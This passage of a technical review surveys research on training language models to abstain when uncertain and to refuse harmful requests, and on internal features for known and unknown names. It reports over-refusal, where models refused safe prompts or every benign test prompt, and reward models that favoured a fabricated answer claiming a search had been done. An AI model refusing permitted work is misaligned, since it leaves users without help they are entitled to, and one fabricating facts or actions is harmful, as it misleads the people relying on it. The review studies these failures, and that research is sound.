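R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples in which the answers to questions it doesn't know are replaced with "I don't know". This made the model abstain about as often as TruthRL did, but it was no more accurate on the questions it answered than it had been before training, so its abstentions were no better than random ones. Gekhman and colleagues got better results with relabelled examples. One possible reason for the difference is that Wei and colleagues labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so the training set still contained right answers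 to many questions that the model usually got wrong.

When Wei and colleagues supplied retrieved documents with each question, TruthRL raised Llama's right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. The training therefore led Llama to get more questions right, even though it answered fewer of them.

### Rewarding an honest confidence figure

A model can also learn to state how confident it is and leave the decision to abstain until afterwards. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, rewards correct answers and adds a score for the stated confidence, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. The added score is based on the Brier penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability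 q, the average penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The Brier penalty would be a bad reward on its own. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average even if it states its confidence as 30%, but it could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. The reward for correct answers removes this incentive, and Che and colleagues recommend giving it more weight than the Brier score.

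With a reward like TruthRL's, the developer sets the penalty for an error before training. With RLCR, the developer can set the penalty, L, once the model is in use, by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below L/(1 + L). One model could therefore work for any penalty, but a model trained for a particular penalty may do better at that penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR-style model on MATH, it matched Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty and scored lower when they did. Reinforced Hesitation is their own method, and they compared it with their own version of RLCR on one small model, so the ranking could easily change.

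### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

"I don't know" is of limited use to someone who has left a necessary fact out of a question. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify what is missing. On an unanswerable question, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference. On an answerable question, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

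Before any of this training, the model abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in Liang and colleagues' main test and correctly explained 0.6%. Afterwards it abstained on 68.1% and explained 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52.2% and explained 46.5%. The small model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers built most of the test from the same sources and in the same way as the examples they used for supervised fine-tuning. On a separate test that the small model had not trained on, its abstention rate rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

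The reward for explaining contributed less to the model's explanations than the supervised examples that came before reinforcement learning. The model still explained 50.2% of the unanswerable questions without the reward, but only 8.5% without the supervised examples, although it abstained almost as often.

When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on 36.2% of them instead of 20.4%. But the penalty makes abstaining score lower than a wrong answer whenever the question has an answer, even if the model has no idea what it is. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and puts the probability that it is unanswerable at u. A wrong guess scores 0, while abstaining with a good explanation scores u − (1 − u) on average. Abstaining therefore scores better than a wrong guess only if u is above 50%, or above 77% if the explanation is wrong.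 This teaches a model to notice gaps in a question, but encourages it to guess on an ordinary question about someone's birthday.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

Using rewards to train a model to abstain also trains it to answer, so a lower error rate doesn't show that it has become better at choosing when to abstain. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a way to separate the two effects. They compared the trained models with the original model, using an external confidence estimate to withhold the original model's least certain answers after it had produced them. They adjusted the confidence threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions.

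With coverage c and an original error rate r₀, the risk is

risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

A, answering ability, is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D, distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model got wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and abstains on 30. Of the 70 answers, 8 have changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, so A is (8 − 3)/70, or 7.1%. Of the 30 abstentions, 24 are on questions it used to get wrong, so D is 80%. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 15.7%.

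Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.29%. Withholding answers based on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to a question differ, reached 84.64%. Withholding them based on the probability the model assigned to its own words reached only 59.47%, so a comparison with that weaker estimate alone would make abstention training look much better. TruthRL did better on answering ability, averaging 5.07%, while withholding scores zero by definition because it leaves the answers unchanged.

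Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two strengths in a method called TAPS, which trains the model on the right-or-wrong reward, then uses a confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold. The best version used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. At matched coverage, its average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, a newer method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

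TAPS and TruthRL performed about equally well. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it was 5.05 points better. On the other two models it was 0.30 points worse on average. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, its overall advantage was only 0.17 points. Even a near-tie weakens the case for training abstention into the model, because TAPS also lets a developer change the coverage at any time. A reward that trains a model to always answer is then less of a problem, if something outside the model can withhold the answer.

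External selection also has drawbacks. Semantic entropy needs several responses to every question, and a probe needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, so Zhang and colleagues had to refit the probe afterwards.

### Why the answer rate can collapse

Zhang and colleagues also retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. In theory, these should have led the models to answer only when their confidence exceeded 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions with the lowest reward for abstaining and 46% with the highest, the opposite of the intended effect.

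Che and colleagues explain how training can push the answer rate to an extreme. In their analysis, the model answers a question with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a number that training adjusts. Answering earns m = q − (1 − q)L on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is p · m. With the KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point v₀, the slope of the objective is

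p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again, either from the reward or from the penalty meant to keep it close to its starting point.

This does harm mainly because the questions share the network's weights, so training cannot set v separately for each question and lower it only on those not worth answering. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and an error loses 4.5 points. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so the hard questions push the shared weights towards abstention more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones push them towards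 answering. As the model stops answering, its average reward climbs from well below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

The KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the penalty for abstaining on all of them is β · log(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points at a β of 0.01, while abstaining avoids an average loss of about 1.3 points. If each wrong answer lost 1 point instead of 4.5, answering every question would score 0.1 points on average in this example, and the model wouldn't collapse.

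Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 held-out questions from the group it was good at fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then started answering most of the questions again.

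They had deliberately chosen a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. They did not test refusals in free text. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models fit the pattern, since one stopped answering and another nearly did before recovering. TruthRL fits it less well, because its models still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

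The way the algorithm scales rewards may explain more of TruthRL's behaviour. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation scores the wrong answer at about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that for questions a model rarely answers, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half. By the same arithmetic, the size of the reward for abstaining stops mattering once a model almost always responds to a question the same way. Coverage would also stay nearly constant if there were few questions that the model had a 25% to 75% chance of answering correctly.

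Che and colleagues propose having the model always answer and training a confidence figure instead, much as RLCR does, so that the model can't learn to stop answering. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

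### Beyond short questions

Nearly all the models in these training experiments are open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the questions have one short answer that a program or a second model can check. A single reward for a whole biography, like a single label, doesn't show which claims the model should leave out. Zhang and colleagues list three open problems for TAPS: larger models, questions answered with retrieved documents, and tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

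## Training models to refuse harmful requests

A model that guesses when it does not know a fact may still decline a request it could fulfil, because safety refusals come from a different training signal. Safety training rewards responses that follow the developer's policy, which restricts subjects such as weapons, crime and self-harm regardless of what the model knows about them.

Refusals therefore vary with the developer. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether recent models would write persuasive text on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request in the test. The GPT and Claude models probably knew enough to write such text.

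### Refusals by base models

Some refusal behaviour exists before any safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests. Each request was formatted as a message to an assistant, and a response counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

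LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, although its pretraining text dates from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals therefore can't have come from ChatGPT transcripts, though other base models might have learned to refuse from them. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may also encourage refusals. One comment reports that Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of the requests, but refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Text prediction would produce this result if polite assistants in the training text usually turn down harmful requests.

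Some of these responses are closer to abstentions. LLaMA 1 sometimes claimed that it didn't understand a request or couldn't carry it out, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal". An explanation suggested in the comments is that people online very often write sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to". Counting refusals by their opening phrases can't separate these responses from refusals made because a request is harmful.

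A base model's refusal rate depends so much on the prompt that the figures don't show that pretraining accounts for about half of a chat model's refusals. They do suggest that later training has less to change. If RLHF reaches the optimum of its objective, a model that refuses a certain request 48% of the time will refuse it 90% of the time when refusing scores about 2.3β more than complying. For a model that starts at 1%, the difference must be about 6.8β. A model being taught to abstain on questions about birthdays may start closer to 1%.

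### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Early assistants learned to refuse largely from human comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one. The researchers fitted a reward model to both sets and trained the assistant with the usual RLHF objective. They set β, the weight of the KL penalty, at only 0.001, so the penalty probably had little effect.

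The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflicted. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance at picking the preferred responses in the other. Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both, especially if they were large. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

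Many early assistants were evasive and gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful request is probably enough to score very well, and that learning to recognise such requests is easier than learning to be helpful. The data also contained little guidance on how to refuse well, because the crowdworkers had picked the worse response at each turn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

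Although these reward models encouraged refusals, they could also penalise an admission of ignorance. In one test conversation, the better response apologised for not knowing the answer and suggested searching for it, while the worse response claimed to have searched and gave wrong figures for the US Electoral College. The reward models gave the worse response a much higher score. The researchers chose this example because it was the worst error of its kind, so it doesn't show how common such errors were. But it directly compares an abstention with a wrong answer, which most studies of reward models don't do.

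### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next method replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticise and rewrite its response according to written principles. In the rewrite, the assistant called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on many such revisions.

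For the reinforcement learning stage, a model compared pairs of responses, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. One principle asked which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores to train the assistant, as before.

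The reward model learned from the judging model's probabilities instead of its plain choices. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the assistant's behaviour. In the formula for fitting reward models, a 60% preference corresponds to a 0.4-point lead in reward score and a 99% preference to a 4.6-point lead, so the limit greatly reduces what the assistant can gain from a harsher refusal.

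The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than one trained on human comparisons of harm. The test favoured the new assistant because crowdworkers were now told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when two responses were equally harmless, while the older assistant was trained on comparisons made without that instruction. Too much training also led to undesirable behaviour in the new assistant, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to hostile questions.

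### Safe requests that look unsafe

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy allows. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, violence in video games, historical events and private details about fictional characters. A model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly changing safe ones. For example, a request about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person.

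They read every response and counted full refusals separately from partial ones, such as a warning followed by an answer. The results below show how models from 2023 responded to the safe prompts. A system prompt is a set of background instructions from the developer.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
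| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that used violent words in a safe context. Most of these refusals acknowledged the context. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Without a system prompt, Mistral answered nearly all the safe prompts, but this result deserves little credit because it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts.

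More than three-quarters of GPT-4's full refusals were responses to questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. The right response is to abstain, since no such number exists, and XSTest doesn't count abstaining as a refusal. But it also counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even an inaccurate one, so a model that made up a number would pass. A low over-refusal rate is therefore not evidence that a model avoids guessing.

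### Rule-based rewards

Human comparisons can produce over-refusal if they cover too few safe requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI training run after which the model had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the test set. The comparisons for safe prompts included too few refusals ranked low, so the reward model hadn't learned to penalize refusals of those prompts.

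Their alternative breaks the policy into short statements that a grading model can check, such as whether a response contains an apology, refuses the request, or criticises the user. The reward is

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

where r comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the φ terms are the grading model's probabilities that particular statements are true. The weights w are fixed before the assistant is trained, by a fitting procedure that tries to put the total for a better response at least 1 point above the total for a worse one. For a harmful request, a brief refusal should rank above a judgemental one, and both should rank above compliance. For a safe request, compliance should rank first.

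Mu and colleagues compared three large models. Members of the research team graded the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rules scored 2.7 percentage points lower on safety than the model trained on human safety comparisons, but its over-refusal rate was 12.3 points lower. The rules also needed only 518 hand-labelled responses. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, three automated graders found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of the rule-trained model's responses, and in 0.2% to 1.2% of the other model's. Whether the reduction in over-refusal justifies the extra unsafe responses depends on how harmful those responses are.

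### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI moved away from training models to either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that the earlier approach relies too much on guessing the user's intent. Many questions about biology or computer security have both legitimate and harmful uses, and a general answer may be safe even when a detailed one isn't.

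Their supervised stage starts by giving a model a request together with the written policy. The model reasons about the policy and then answers directly, gives general guidance without operational detail, or refuses with a reason and alternatives. The researchers filter out unsafe answers and fine-tune the model on the rest, with the policy removed from the prompt. The model therefore learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In reinforcement learning, it receives

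reward = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An explanation or a safe alternative also counts towards h.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a model to answer with a broad overview of commonly known methods. With invented scores, a detailed manual might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, and the overview might get 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6 respectively, so training favours the overview.

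Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe on others, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On malicious requests overall, its safe responses scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and useful alternatives score 3.

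Ratings from human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy are better evidence. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The method also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model trained to refuse. However, the two models differ in much more than safety training.

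This reward does little to train a model to admit ignorance. A made-up birthday and "I don't know" are usually both safe, so s is 1 for each and only h can differ. OpenAI also applied the reward only to safety-related prompts.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Recent models still show a trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, shows that on programming tasks related to computer security, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic (2026) reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

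Besides training its models to refuse, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that can block a request or response. In September, Anthropic (2026) said that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses because the model is more capable in computer security. They trigger more often than those for Opus 5.

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's test. On Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard, the same model refused 33% of the prompts classed as benign, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% and Grok 4.20 refused 3%. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests the testers used and how they decided they were harmless.

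### Written rules on refusing and not knowing

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how the company intends its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the October 2025 version, a model should follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion. OpenAI intended an earlier 2025 revision to cover every reason for refusing in a single section, "Stay in bounds".

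OpenAI's Model Spec has separate rules for when a model doesn't know the answer. The October version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline in the February 2025 version, the level that context can most easily override. It lists the rules against lying and factual errors at the stronger "user" level.

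Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution. For Sonnet 5, it reports separate results for adherence to that constitution, resistance to misuse, and hallucination. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on all three.

Rules about when a model should admit ignorance are also harder to turn into a reward than safety rules. A grader can often tell whether a response breaks a safety rule from the request and response alone. The grader also needs the right answer, or some evidence of what the model has learned, to tell whether the model should have said "I don't know".

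## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can get some evidence of what a model has learned by reading its internal activity while it processes a question. They can also change that activity and see whether the response changes. In the models examined this way, familiar and unfamiliar names tend to produce different activity, and changing that activity can make a model abstain or invent an answer.

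### Features for known and unknown names

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

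x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here the d's are fixed directions, b is a constant vector, and each a is the strength of one direction for that token. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty for each nonzero a, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call a direction a feature if they can associate it with a concept.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate the entities a model knows about from those it doesn't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, complete statements about them, such as where a player was born. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded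 the rest. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, since a model can correctly guess some facts about an entity it has never come across.

They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find features that worked for every kind of entity, they ranked them by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and kept the highest. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Turquoise Submarine", "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

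Such features might only reflect how predictable a name is, because the words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability the model assigned to each token. They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows the share of titles on which each feature was active.

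| Feature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |
| "Unknown" | 76% | 55% | 53% |

The difference was in the expected direction in all three models, but the "unknown" feature was inactive on nearly half of the titles in both Gemma models. Some new songs may share titles with older ones, and Ferrando and colleagues concede that some titles may have been in the training data. Names that researchers invent for a test are less likely to appear there.

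### Steering a chat model with its base model's features

The Gemma autoencoders came from the base models and ordinary pretraining text, but Ferrando and colleagues used the features they found to change how the chat models responded. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction to a token's vector:

new x = x + α · d

The researchers applied the steering at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" feature, the model abstained on almost 100% of them for every kind of entity, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write in the feature's direction, abstentions fell sharply.

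Adding the "known" feature had a weaker effect, lowering the abstention rate only slightly. In one example, however, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Without steering, the model had declined to answer about him.

Since these features already exist in the base model, fine-tuning probably didn't have to create a way of detecting unfamiliar names. Google included examples of abstention in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data, and these may have taught the model to abstain when an existing feature was active. That would help explain why a model trained on labelled abstentions can also abstain on names that weren't in the examples. This is an inference, because the experiment changed finished models and did not follow the features through fine-tuning.

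The steering was also very strong. The researchers set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the vector it was added to. The results could be erratic. In one example, the unsteered model said that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At an α of 400 it replied that it couldn't find any information about him, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it abstained again. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" feature did not reduce abstention.

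Part of the effect seems to come through attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In Gemma 2 2B, certain heads in the later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads brings up "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced this attention, so the feature may also make it harder for the model to retrieve stored facts.

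A later attempt to use such a feature was less successful. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) found one in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The feature separated known from unknown entities fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the probability of correctly ranking a randomly chosen pair, here one known and one unknown entity, and guessing would give 0.5. But steering with this feature alone did not make the model's abstentions match its knowledge any better.

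### Claude 3.5 Haiku's default

Ferrando and colleagues studied one or two features at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the effects of many features on one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. For a given prompt, they could calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the activity of the others and the probability of the next token. They drew the strongest effects as a diagram and grouped similar features by hand. Because the substitute only approximates the real network, each diagram is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

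They began with an unknown person, Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As with an unknown birthday, a plausible guess is a good prediction of text. When a user asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the same model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The diagram for the start of the apology contains these steps:

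1. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one.
2. Features that are active in any conversation in the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push it towards an apology.
3. The tokens of Batkin's name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features. These strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
4. The push towards an apology is stronger than the push towards a sport, so the response begins with "I apologize".

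The prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan also contains a name and the chat format, but features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The push towards naming a sport is then stronger than the push towards declining, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

Under this account, Haiku abstains unless recognising something stops it, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks a fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour. The pickleball completion shows that this default depends on the chat format, since the weights were the same both times.

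### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

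The "can't answer" features were active for Batson, and the "known answer" features were not. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku's recognition of Karpathy's name suppressed the default, and the model then produced the most plausible title it could.

They changed the features in each prompt to test this account.

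| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known" features strengthened | Names a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features suppressed | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Doesn't abstain |
| Batson's paper | "Known answer" features strengthened | Hallucinates |
| Karpathy's paper | "Known" features strongly suppressed | Eventually abstains |

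Four of the five results fit the account, but the failure with Jordan's "unknown name" features does not, because those features should have made the model abstain. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The Karpathy result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a strong enough push towards an apology could produce one whether or not weak suppression caused the original mistake. A better test would be to check, across several hundred researchers of varying fame, whether the activity of the "known" features predicts which researchers Haiku invents papers for.

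The examples are also limited to cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their cases prove that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, but do not guarantee that it operates in others. According to Anthropic, analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, so studying a large sample would take a lot of work.

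If this account is right, models should invent facts most often about people whose names they recognise but about whom they have learned little. Adam Kalai, a published researcher, might be one of these people. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for his birthday, but these studies did not look inside that model.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers study open models instead. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half answerable and half not. KUQ contains questions to which nobody has a definite answer, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue questions require several documents,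 one of which may be missing.

They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token. They took the raw score of the best token that would start an answer and subtracted the score of the best token that would start an abstention:

margin = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

The abstaining tokens were 17 typical openings, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and every other token counted as answering. A margin of +3 means the most likely answering token is about 20 times as probable as the most likely abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so for these questions the first token usually determines whether the model answers.

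The margin was higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and describe it as a failure of control, because the model answers despite carrying a signal that the question is unanswerable.

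The models also made the opposite error, declining about 29% of the answerable questions on average. Qwen 3.5 9B, which answered the fewest unanswerable questions, declined 45% of the answerable ones. On this test, then, the models had no general bias towards answering.

Not every unsupported commitment is a hallucination, either. One of the study's two worked examples asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can, which counted as an error because the benchmark labels the question unanswerable. In the other example, a passage reports that many of the Labour party's key figures did not return to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did. Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's did not, which is true but fails to point out that the question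 is mistaken.

### Early pushes and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the margin. Each attention head adds its output to the token's vector, as does each MLP block, the part of a layer that processes one token position at a time. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions:

margin ≈ constant + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

where each v is the amount one component adds. A positive v favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

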